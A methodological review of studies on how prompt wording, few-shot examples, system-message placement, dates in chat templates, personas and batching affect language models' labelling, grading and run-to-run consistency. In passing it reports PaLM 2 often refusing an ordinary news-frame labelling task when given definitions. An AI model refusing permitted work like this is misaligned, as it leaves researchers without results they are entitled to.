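Adding the twelve examples multiplied the number of failures by 37. (The paper's figure of 38 comes from dividing rounded percentages.) But Madhavan and colleagues counted a reply like "Classification: Conspiracy" as a failure because the extra word broke the required form, even though the reply names a permitted category. They say the examples added prefixes and other text that drew the model away from that form. If the examples contained the prefix, the model was copying them, and the extractor was written for a different form. A line of code that removed the prefix would have recovered those answers.

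The third prompt contained six examples and produced no failures of this kind, so the presence of examples alone was not the cause. The cause must be their number, their layout or the guidance around them, and the three prompts differ in all of these.

The same 337 failures also include labels the model actually invented, such as "None" and "Not Applicable". These can be sensible answers, because the collection contained ordinary announcements, including one about support for women and minorities in science, and the label set had no option for texts that aren't manipulative. With the first prompt, the model assigned one of the six techniques to 887 of the 900 texts, so some of those valid answers were probably wrong. The study did not measure accuracy against reference labels, so it remains unclear whether the few-shot prompt led the model to wrongly label fewer texts as manipulative. Adding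 "none of these" to the label set would have been a better way to find out.

The counts themselves need some caution. One printed failure had five of six replies that correctly chose "Discrediting", which doesn't fit the stated rule.

### Definitions, scores and explanations

The wording of an instruction can change validity and accuracy in opposite directions. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), which appeared in a conference volume a year later as *What's in a Prompt?* (2025). They used prompts with no examples on ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon 7B. The models labelled comments as toxic or not, sentences from film reviews by sentiment, replies to rumours by stance, and headlines about gun violence by news frame, meaning the angle they took.

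The prompts varied in whether they defined the labels, whether they asked for one label or a probability for every label, whether they requested an explanation, and whether they were full or shortened. Combining these options gave 16 prompts per task, except for sentiment, which had eight because it had no published definitions. The experiment produced 362,928 replies. The accuracy figures include only valid answers.

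This is what happened when the prompt asked for probabilities instead of a label.

| Model and task | Valid: label | Valid: probabilities | Right among valid: label | Right among valid: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, news frame | 99.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| Falcon 7B, news frame | 83.3% | 19.4% | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| PaLM 2, rumour stance | 97.4% | 74.0% | 67.4% | 53.2% |
| PaLM 2, sentiment | 77.0% | 92.6% | 57.5% | 49.7% |

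Asking for probabilities adds an arithmetic condition, because they have to sum to 1. Models often gave every label the same number or went over 1 in total. In the last row, however, asking for probabilities raised validity by 16 points. When asked for a sentiment label, PaLM 2 tended to reply "negative", although the list offered only "very negative" and "somewhat negative". When asked for probabilities, it used the exact labels more often, but its valid answers were less accurate.

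On the news frames task, definitions raised ChatGPT's validity rate from 90% to 99% and its accuracy among valid answers from 53% to 68%. They lowered the validity rates of the other two models, Falcon's from 65% to 38% and PaLM 2's from 40% to under 1%. PaLM 2 often refused the task altogether, and listing the labels would not fix that.

Asking for an explanation raised Falcon's validity rate on rumour stance from 34% to 55%. On sentiment, it hardly affected ChatGPT's validity rate but lowered its accuracy from 46% to 36%. ChatGPT labelled 54% of sentences neutral when asked for an explanation, compared with 20% when not asked and 18% for human raters. A researcher tracking public opinion would have reached quite different conclusions from the same text depending on which prompt they used.

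Falcon's results on toxicity show that a model can give mostly valid answers and still be wrong most of the time. About 88% of its answers were valid, but only 28% of those were right. It called at least 78% of the comments toxic, while people had called 17% toxic. Accuracy can also mislead when one label dominates. People had marked 84% of the rumour replies as plain comments, so a program that always answered "comment" would have scored 84%, while none of the three models averaged more than 62%.

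These models date from 2023, and Atreja and colleagues warn against generalizing the effects to other models. Still, the results show that an added request, even a reasonable one, can change the distribution of valid labels, and the validity rate does not measure this change.

### How often models leave the label set

When given a short list of clear labels, many models now almost always choose one of them. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini each gave 1,200 answers with no extraction failures, with or without examples. In Atreja and colleagues' study, when the prompt asked for a plain label, at most 0.1% of ChatGPT's answers were invalid on any task, compared with 17% to 28% of Falcon's on the three tasks with more than two labels.

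Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to rate the toxicity of news comments on a four-option scale. They still had to discard 198 of 13,665 comment threads (1.4%) because Sonnet gave no option letter for at least one comment in each. The rate of missing answers per comment was probably much lower, since the threads they kept averaged between four and five comments. In the discarded threads, 9% of comments were toxic, compared with 7.5% in the rest, so the missing answers were not quite random.

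The validity of the labels was a larger problem in that study. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" as toxic, and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, describe the invalid answers in an experiment where they were common. They showed ten open models a sentence with two paraphrases or translations, labelled hyp1 and hyp2. One contained a hallucination, here meaning content that the original sentence does not support. The models had to name the one with the hallucination in at most five tokens. Each model received six versions of the question, all without examples, and the instructions allowed only "hyp1" or "hyp2" as an answer.

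The paper shows the invalid rates only as shaded bars, but it describes the causes. The two Mixtral models tended to reply that both candidates were hallucinations or that neither was. An instruction-tuned 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-SW3, a model built for Scandinavian languages, often replied that it was hard to say without more context. The small EuroLLM models sometimes started to translate or paraphrase the sentence instead of judging it. One printed reply consists only of the word "Hypothesis", apparently because the five-token limit cut it off before the number.

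The prompt's wording greatly affected some models' scores. Adding an opening that described GPT-SW3 as a specialised AI judge lowered its F1 on English paraphrases from 0.45 to 0.07, and Gogoulou and colleagues report that most of its answers to this prompt were invalid. The larger Mixtral model scored 0.41 when asked which candidate contradicted the original and 0.85 when asked which one supported it.

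Mixtral's "neither" may have been correct in some of those cases. In this dataset, a candidate counts as a hallucination even if it only adds something to the original. If the original says "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination, but it contradicts nothing. For such items, neither of the two labels was a right answer to the question about contradiction, although one was for the question about support. Stating the permitted answers more firmly would have replaced a correct but invalid answer with a guess.

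### The criterion given to an LLM grader

An LLM grader is also classifying text when it decides whether another model's answer is right. It usually has very few labels, often just 0 and 1, so its grades depend almost entirely on how the evaluator defines them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers from three small open models to 300 general questions. A person marked each answer as hallucinated or not, and seven LLM graders then marked the same answers.

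They compared two criteria for hallucination. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the short reference answer does not support. Under the second, which the human marks followed, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or states a specific detail that is false. For example, if the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day and the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the first criterion but not under the second.

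The first prompt stated the first criterion in a few lines. The second prompt gave the second criterion with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a third version added more rules for unusual cases. The table shows how many of the 900 verdicts differed from the human verdicts, with totals summed from the published counts.

| Grader | Unsupported by reference | Contradicted or false | Same, with more rules |
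|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 385 | 123 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 270 | 124 | 125 |
| GPT-5-nano | 222 | 155 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 127 | 112 | 125 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 242 | 187 | 200 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 326 | 217 | 227 |
| Llama 3 8B | 324 | 286 | 309 |

Changing the criterion removed two thirds of GPT-5.4's disagreements with the human marks. The extra rules in the last column changed little for the stronger graders and made the weaker ones slightly worse. For comparison, two people who independently marked 300 of the answers disagreed on 29, which would be 87 in 900. Every verdict in the table is a valid label, so none of the improvement comes from better formatting.

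The first two prompts also differ in length and structure, which could have caused the difference in results. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more versions for GPT-5-mini. One gave the first criterion the structure of the longer prompt and did not detectably improve the results. The other stated the second criterion tersely and agreed with the human marks at least as well as the long version did. They also deleted the additional material from answers and graded them again under the first criterion. The share of acceptable answers that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

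GPT-5.4's 385 disagreements with the human marks should not all be counted as mistakes. The first prompt told graders to treat the reference as the truth and to use no outside knowledge, so a grader that rejected "cerulean" was following the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed much closer to the human marks with the same prompt, perhaps because it applied the instruction less literally, although the study does not establish why. The experiment shows that the evaluator has to decide which question the grader should answer, a choice that the model's strength did not settle.

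The right criterion was also not enough for every grader. With it, Llama 3 8B's false alarms fell from 216 to 26, but its missed hallucinations rose from 108 to 260. The model had passed a check on six simple cases, so it could apply the criterion to easy examples but not reliably to real answers.

### Examples for graders

None of those three prompts contained worked judgements. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of such examples in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then swapped their order and asked again. A fair grader should prefer the same answer both times. Adding three worked judgements to the prompt, one for each possible verdict, raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5%.

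*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* uses a prompt without examples by default. The longer prompt with examples cost about four times as much, and it was unclear whether the examples introduced new biases. Measuring consistency can't settle that, because a grader that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Classification experiments give some reason for concern, since models can lean toward the labels in their examples even when every answer is valid. To tell whether examples improve a grader's judgement or only make its bias more consistent, an evaluator would have to vary the mix of verdicts in the examples and compare each set of results with human judgements. If a grader passes more answers whenever more of its examples show a pass, the examples are shifting its threshold.

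### When examples add more than a list of labels

In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B classified 15,160 tweets by ten kinds of humanitarian information, such as "requests or urgent needs", and by four types of disaster. This is the clearest test because every prompt in the table already listed both sets of labels. The prompts also required a fixed format, and some included five or ten examples.

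| Examples | Kind of information | Type of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 62.7% |
| Picked by hand | 32.7% | 46.7% |
| Fixed random sample | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| Most similar labelled tweets | 64.1% | 85.7% |

The examples cannot have helped by revealing the label set. They may have improved the format of the answers, which we can't check because the paper gives no validity rates, but the differences between the kinds of example suggest that content mattered too. Hand-picked examples made both scores worse than using no examples, perhaps because people choose textbook cases and real tweets are messier. Using similar tweets as examples gave the largest gain, though some of it may have come from the model copying the label of a near match.

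Even that gain depended on the set-up. In another part of the same study, Han and colleagues retrieved three similar tweets by a different method. When they did this for every test item, accuracy on the ten categories fell from 41.8% to 38.2% or lower. A retrieved tweet can be about the same flood as the test tweet but belong to a different category, so its label can lead the model to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 49.2% when they added the tweets only where the model's first answer had low confidence, and to 55.0% when they chose among the retrieved tweets by comparing their labels with that first answer. After they trained the model on labelled tweets, accuracy reached 79.6%, and retrieved examples no longer helped.

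A prompt cannot make a model reliably separate two categories that the labels do not clearly separate. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 on cases where their model had confused "other relevant information" with "not humanitarian", and GPT-4 agreed with the reference label in only 3.3% of them. The selection favoured hard cases, but the result suggests that the two categories need to be defined more clearly or merged.

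Definitions already written for people may supply much of the instruction a model needs. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) prompted four language models with codebooks, the written rules that human annotators follow, from three tasks in experimental economics. The models reached 82% to 88% agreement with human annotators. In the task of recognising promises in messages, the choice of model explained most of the variation in accuracy.

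Examples are therefore most worth testing when a model follows format instructions poorly, or when a label's name leaves unclear what it covers and nobody has written a usable rule. In the first case, a single example may be enough. In the second, randomly drawn examples that cover every label are a safer start than hand-picked ones, and their answers should have exactly the form the extractor requires. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, which used a capable model and four well-understood topics, the gains from examples were too small to distinguish from chance.

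## Experiments on system messages

An evaluator can put the rule "Reply with one topic name and nothing else" in the system message or in the user's turn. The chat template marks each placement with different special tokens, called role tokens. The table shows four ways to send the AG News task.

| Layout | What the model receives, in order |
|---|---|
| Rule in the system message | system token, rule, user token, article, assistant token |
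| Rule in the user's turn | user token, rule, article, assistant token |
| Examples as one block of text | system token, rule, both examples with their labels, user token, article, assistant token |
| Examples as earlier turns | system token and rule; for each example, a user token, its article, an assistant token and its label; then user token, test article, assistant token |

In every layout, the model's answer starts right after the last assistant token. When the examples are earlier turns, a bare label has already appeared in that position twice. When the examples are a block in the system message, the labels follow the word "Category:", so they show less directly how a reply should begin. Molfese and colleagues used earlier turns and Long and colleagues used a block, but neither study compared the two.

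Developers can train a model to rank the system message above the user's turn. In an example from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), the system message forbids copyrighted content and the user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. A model trained this way should refuse. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) credits this ranking to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, which puts system messages above user messages and user messages above text returned by tools. Later researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to follow it. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models on a similar ranking, with a developer message between the system and user messages.

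This training changes the probabilities of tokens, but nothing checks the finished reply against the rule in the system message. Suppose a model would start its reply with "The" 90% of the time and with a topic name 10% of the time, and a system message tells it to start with a topic name. If the message raises the total probability of topic names to 45%, "The" still has 55%, so at temperature 0 the reply still begins with "The". If the message raises the total to 99%, the reply begins with a topic name at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 about 1% of replies still begin with something else.

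### The same text in two places

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by placing the same block of five examples at different positions in the prompt. These are the average accuracies.

| Position of the examples | AG News | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the system message | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| End of the system message | 80.5% | 69.5% |
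| Start of the user's turn | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| End of the user's turn, after the question | 77.3% | 45.2% |

MMLU scores did not differ significantly among the first three positions, but they were much lower when the examples came after the question. Cohere 8B scored only 5% with the examples there. Guessing would score about 25%, so most of its replies probably contained no recognisable answer letter.

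The study has some odd results. On MNLI, an entailment test with three labels, every model scored between 29% and 36% in every position, about what guessing would give. The two Cohere models scored 92% to 97% on MMLU when the examples came before the question, far above a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A fault in the data or the answer extractor seems likely. The system message for AG News also contradicts itself, since it asks for only the category name and then for a JSON object in which the name would be one field. The extractor accepts both formats and labels unrecognised replies "other", but the paper does not report how many there were.

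Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, put the same rules about form in either the system message or the user's turn. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words, and a program checked each rule. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's turn, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. One Qwen model gained 5.1 points, another lost 1.8, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The confidence intervals seem to treat the 160 checks on a single essay as independent, so the smallest of these effects may be noise.

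The number of rules mattered much more than their position. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays when there were ten rules and in none when there were 80. If each group of ten had succeeded independently 94% of the time, about 60% of essays would have followed all 80, so the rules probably interfered with one another. This is a reason not to add dozens of other rules to a label test, which needs only one or two about form.

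*SCOPE* (2025) found a different trade-off with agents on GAIA, a test of tasks that take many steps. Accuracy was 32.7% without added guidelines, 41.2% with guidelines in the user's turn and 46.1% with the same guidelines in the system message. These percentages fit a test of 165 tasks, so the two positions differ by only eight tasks. Guidelines in the user's turn reduced errors more, by 42% compared with 15% in the system message. The paper suggests that the agent followed the guidelines more strictly when they were in the user's turn and gave up too early. Evaluators want a model to follow format rules strictly, but GAIA has no fixed label set on which to test this.

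The layout of a system message can also matter. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026), rewriting a set of definitions from prose into JSON lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 91.3% to 78.8% and GPT-4.1's from 89.6% to 82.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about three points. The paper calls such effects minor, but a loss of 12.5 points is substantial. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues, 2025) listed travel categories with hyphens, numbers or letters. Of four methods of writing prompts automatically, the choice mattered only for the one whose final prompts did not define the categories. In the medical survey *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026), seven models gave similar answers whether the system message used paragraphs, bullet points or both.

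There is little controlled evidence on strict wording in system messages. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), examples alone did not make Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct keep to the required format. The researchers then told the model in a system message that it "must strictly follow" the format in the examples and end with a set sentence, but they give no compliance rates with or without this message. The best evidence on strictness is still Wang, Ma and colleagues' comparison of mild and strict instructions. None of these studies measures how the validity rate changes when a single rule such as "reply only with the topic name" moves from the user's turn to the system message.

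### Changing only the date

A system message can contain text that the evaluator did not write. The default chat templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert the current date above the evaluator's own message, and some companies that host models add it on their servers. The same test may therefore use a slightly different prompt on different days. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changes scores.

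The experiment covered nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and six datasets. The prompts differed only in the date, which ranged over every day of 2024. The three multiple-choice tests used first-token scoring, so every answer was valid and the date could change only which letter was chosen. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst dates, averaged over the nine models.

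| Test | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| GPQA | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| Average | 2.52 | 2.27 |

Adding examples narrowed the average gap for five models and widened it for four. The gap fell from 3.46 to 1.77 points for gpt-oss 20B but rose from 2.88 to 3.40 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

The gaps were larger when models wrote out their answers, at 7.75 points on the GSM8K word problems and 4.81 on the HumanEval programming tasks. On the sixth dataset, which tests translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech, the average gaps were 1.5 to 1.9 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on MMLU also varied more from date to date when it reasoned step by step.

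No date was better for models in general. On the multiple-choice tests, two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. The answers that changed were mostly ones to which the model had assigned a lower probability. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 42% on questions where the date changed the answer and 84% on the rest. Without any date, every model's accuracy was within the range it had across the year's dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template or, where that is impossible, using one fixed date and reporting it.

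They also tested GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025, with an empty system message, temperature 0 and reasoning off. Its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, so ordinary randomness is an unlikely cause. But the researchers could not set the date, so they could not distinguish its effect from that of other changes OpenAI may have made to its servers between days.

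### How large the date effect is

The paper's appendix lists 14,042 questions for MMLU, but 16 of the 18 published MMLU gaps are whole multiples of 1/285. That suggests the researchers used a subset of 285 questions, five for each of the 57 subjects. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, although the appendix lists 1,319 problems. Several ARC-Challenge gaps are impossible with the 1,172 questions listed. If the researchers used these subsets, the average gap on MMLU is six or seven questions and the gap on GSM8K is about ten. GPQA has only 198 questions, so each one is worth half a percentage point.

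The gap between the best and worst of many runs also grows with the number of runs, because each run is another chance of an extreme score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 1.1 standard deviations for two runs, 2.7 for seven and 5.9 for a year of daily runs. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was about half a point. Two dates picked at random would therefore differ by about 0.6 points on average, although the best and worst dates of the year were 2.11 points apart. (The normal distribution would predict a yearly gap of about 3 points, so it is only a rough guide.)

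The GSM8K gap also includes ordinary sampling noise. The models sampled their solutions at their default temperatures, with a fixed random seed that made repeated runs identical. A new date slightly changes the probabilities, which can lead the model to sample a different solution, much as a new seed would. A standard deviation of 1.3 points, less than two questions in 132, could produce the whole 7.75-point gap over a year, so the larger gap does not prove that the date affects reasoning more.

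The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) allows a fairer comparison because it does not keep growing as runs are added. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated it for several sources of variation in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU.

| What changed | Versions compared | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system message | 6 | 0.78% |
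| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 | 0.48% |

The six system messages ranged from an empty one to one that called the model highly intelligent. None contained a format rule, so rewording them changed this model's accuracy only slightly, about as much as changing the date did. The paper concludes that the date matters more than hardware and batching, but a standard deviation estimated from three versions can easily be off by half.

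### Differences between system messages and between replies

System messages matter more on some tests than on others. If one message scores higher than another, it may be better, or the model may have sampled luckier replies under it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate these two effects. Suppose each of N system messages gets M replies to the same question, and pₙ is the true chance of success under message n. The expected variance of the N observed averages is

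(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the mean of the pₙ. The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of replies grows, and the second is the real difference between the messages. For example, take two messages with success rates of 70% and 50%. With ten replies each, the noise term is 0.0115 and the real difference is 0.0100, so the worse message could easily come out ahead. With 100 replies each, the noise falls to 0.00115.

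Gao and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 system messages, then collected 128 replies to each question under each message. The questions were AIME 2024 mathematics problems and practice questions for IFBench, which tests whether replies obey strict rules about their output. The real differences between system messages were larger than the sampling noise on the IFBench questions but smaller on AIME, even with 128 replies. Averaging over more AIME problems shrank the differences further, because a message that helped with one problem often hurt with another.

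An automatic search for a better system message improved scores on IFBench but not on AIME. IFBench marks a reply as successful if it obeys the stated rules, whether or not its content is true. The paper also reports that when the researchers searched using only the two AIME problems that best distinguished the messages, they found one that also raised scores on other mathematics tests. A system message can therefore improve correctness, but its effect on form was much easier to find in this model.

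### Personas

Many system messages assign the model a role, or persona, such as "You are an expert in biology". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested personas on 2,410 factual questions with four model families and found no improvement over prompts without a persona.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure is for the worst of several personas, so it tends to grow with the number compared. The study extracted answers by matching text patterns, so some of the loss could come from replies that didn't match.

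Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report a clearer loss of accuracy. Across their six models, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest, but do not directly test, that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. The drop is much larger than the half-point standard deviation across the six system messages in *Dating the Model*, one of which also called the model an expert. The difference in models or the length of the personas may explain this.

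Hu and colleagues also moved the persona between the system message and the user's turn. The position mattered for Llama but made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral. A persona seems to offer little benefit and some risk in a label test, and it does not specify which answers the test allows.

### When instructions conflict

A format rule can also conflict with another instruction in the same prompt. Laddha and colleagues wrote 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, 240 of them about output format. For example, the system message might ask for field names styled like accountName while the user asks for names like account-name. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters, and a program checked which instruction each reply followed. Most of the instructions were a single line.

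The table shows the range of results within each family, excluding replies that followed neither instruction. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which a user's instruction conflicted with a saved note.

| Family | System instruction, sent first, beats a later one | First instruction wins, same message | First instruction wins, separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6–17% | 72–90% | 25–48% |
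| Qwen 3.5 | 12–42% | 80–95% | 23–63% |
| gpt-oss | 63–76% | 75–76% | 53% |

The Qwen models usually ignored the system message when a later message contradicted it. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank instructions, and their format puts the system instruction in the developer message. When these models followed one of the two conflicting instructions, they usually followed the developer message. But across all conflicts, including those where the reply followed neither instruction, the larger model followed the developer message in 51% of cases and the smaller one in 35%.

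To separate the effect of a message's role from that of its position, Laddha and colleagues put the same words at the start of the prompt, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 points. This drop did not appear in the format tasks, which are the closest to label tests. In those tasks, the gpt-oss models followed the instruction 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the developer message. The templates put descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message, which may explain part of the difference between the kinds of task.

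Evaluators can create such conflicts by accident, as with the forecasting prompt that quoted a lettered reading question. The safest remedy is to delete the competing instruction. If it has to stay, it may help to put the format rule at the top of the user turn that contains it, because models in every family usually followed the first of two instructions in one message. Evaluators have to look for conflicts in the prompt, since at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged.

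## Measurements of variance over repeated runs and reworded prompts

A model's scores can vary across repeated runs of the same prompts, even at temperature 0, where its replies should be identical. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and two Llama 3 models at this setting. Each model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, both without examples and with three or five. No model gave repeatable scores on every set, and on some sets the best and worst of the ten scores were 5 to 15 percentage points apart.

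### Agreement on the text and on the answer

Atil and colleagues measure repeatability in two ways. Text agreement is the share of questions for which all ten replies are identical, character by character. Answer agreement is the share for which the extractor finds the same answer, correct or not, in all ten replies.

Text agreement can be much lower than answer agreement. On a set of 250 questions asking which edit of a band's or film's name is funny, GPT-4o with examples in the prompt had 0% text agreement and 95.2% answer agreement. The wording of its replies varied on every question, but its choice rarely did. Varied wording doesn't affect the score as long as the extractor can find the answer in every reply. A stricter extractor could fail on some wordings and record those answers as missing.

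The table averages the published figures over the eight sets.

| Model | Same text, no examples | Same text, examples | Same answer, no examples | Same answer, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 52% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 17% | 76% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 43% | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 23% | 64% | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 16% | 66% | 49% |
| All five | 29% | 30% | 73% | 73% |

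Examples made the answers of three models more repeatable and those of the other two less so, with no net effect on the average. (At least one of the underlying figures must be wrong. Identical texts contain identical answers, so answer agreement can't be lower than text agreement, but on one set GPT-3.5 Turbo has 95.6% for answers and 97.2% for text.)

These models evidently did not reply with a bare letter, even after seeing examples, or their texts would have matched far more often. Atil and colleagues suggest that later work try telling the model to answer with a single letter. They found that shorter replies correlated with higher agreement on both measures, but this may be because harder questions produce both longer replies and less certain answers. Length could also plausibly lower agreement directly, because every extra token is another chance for two runs to diverge. If that chance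 were 0.1% per token, two one-token replies would match 99.9% of the time and two 300-token replies 74%.

Scores vary much less than individual answers do, because most of the changes cancel out within a run. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o with examples got 44 right in all ten runs, 12 wrong in all ten, and the other 44 right in only some runs. Its median score was 69%. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting each of those 44 questions right, the standard deviation of its score would be √(44 × 0.25) = 3.3 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 10 points apart.

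The paper's discussion confuses these quantities in one place. It reports that Mixtral's accuracy on the same questions varied by 72 points, from 3% to 75%. But Mixtral answered 3 questions correctly in every run, and there were 75 that it answered correctly at least once, so its accuracy in a single run may never have been close to either figure.

### How batching changes an answer

A company that hosts a model processes many users' prompts in batches to make better use of its chips. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the software adds up the numbers inside the model. Because computers round after each step, that order can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

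Rounding differences inside a model are very small, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. From that token on, the model is continuing a different text. The rounding can vary with batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, so an evaluator who sends the same prompt twice can get two different replies at temperature 0.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate that batching and other speed optimisations caused the variation they saw, because they didn't control the hosted models. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware without optimisations, its replies were identical every time. This suggests that the serving software caused the variation, but it doesn't separate the effect of batching from that of the other optimisations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested batching specifically, using eight batch sizes, and found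 that changing the batch size moved Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score nearly as much as rewording its system message did.

Batch-invariant software, which became available for some open models in 2025, adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It usually runs somewhat slower. It does not make answers more likely to be right, because it only ensures that the model resolves near-ties between tokens the same way on every run.

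Some newer models don't let the user set the temperature to 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) reports this limit for GPT-5. Cunha and Macedo ran the same prompt, which included examples, three times, and each time GPT-5 wrote 258 test cases for small software designs. From their counts, the three runs produced 247, 251 and 246 valid test cases. Totals can therefore be steady without control over temperature, though three runs of a writing task are weak evidence about tests that ask for labels.

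### Repeated answers from small and medium-sized models

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, deliberately kept the temperature above 0, asking open models each question ten times at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The prompt asked for the letter first, then an explanation, but the researchers usually stopped the reply after three tokens, so the models had no room to reason. They counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten. Some of the results on MMLU-Redux follow.

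| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent answers | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 10% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. For the small Llama model, raising the temperature cut the share of consistent answers from 79% to 50% but lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Within each setting, its accuracy over the ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss how much the individual answers varied.

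The medium-sized models answered much more consistently, even when they were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B got about 19% of the questions wrong at temperature 0.3, and it gave nearly all of those wrong answers at least nine times, so repeating the test would not have exposed the errors. The smaller model's consistent answers were right more often at temperature 1.0 (86%) than at 0.3 (73%), probably because its lower-confidence answers vary more at a higher temperature.

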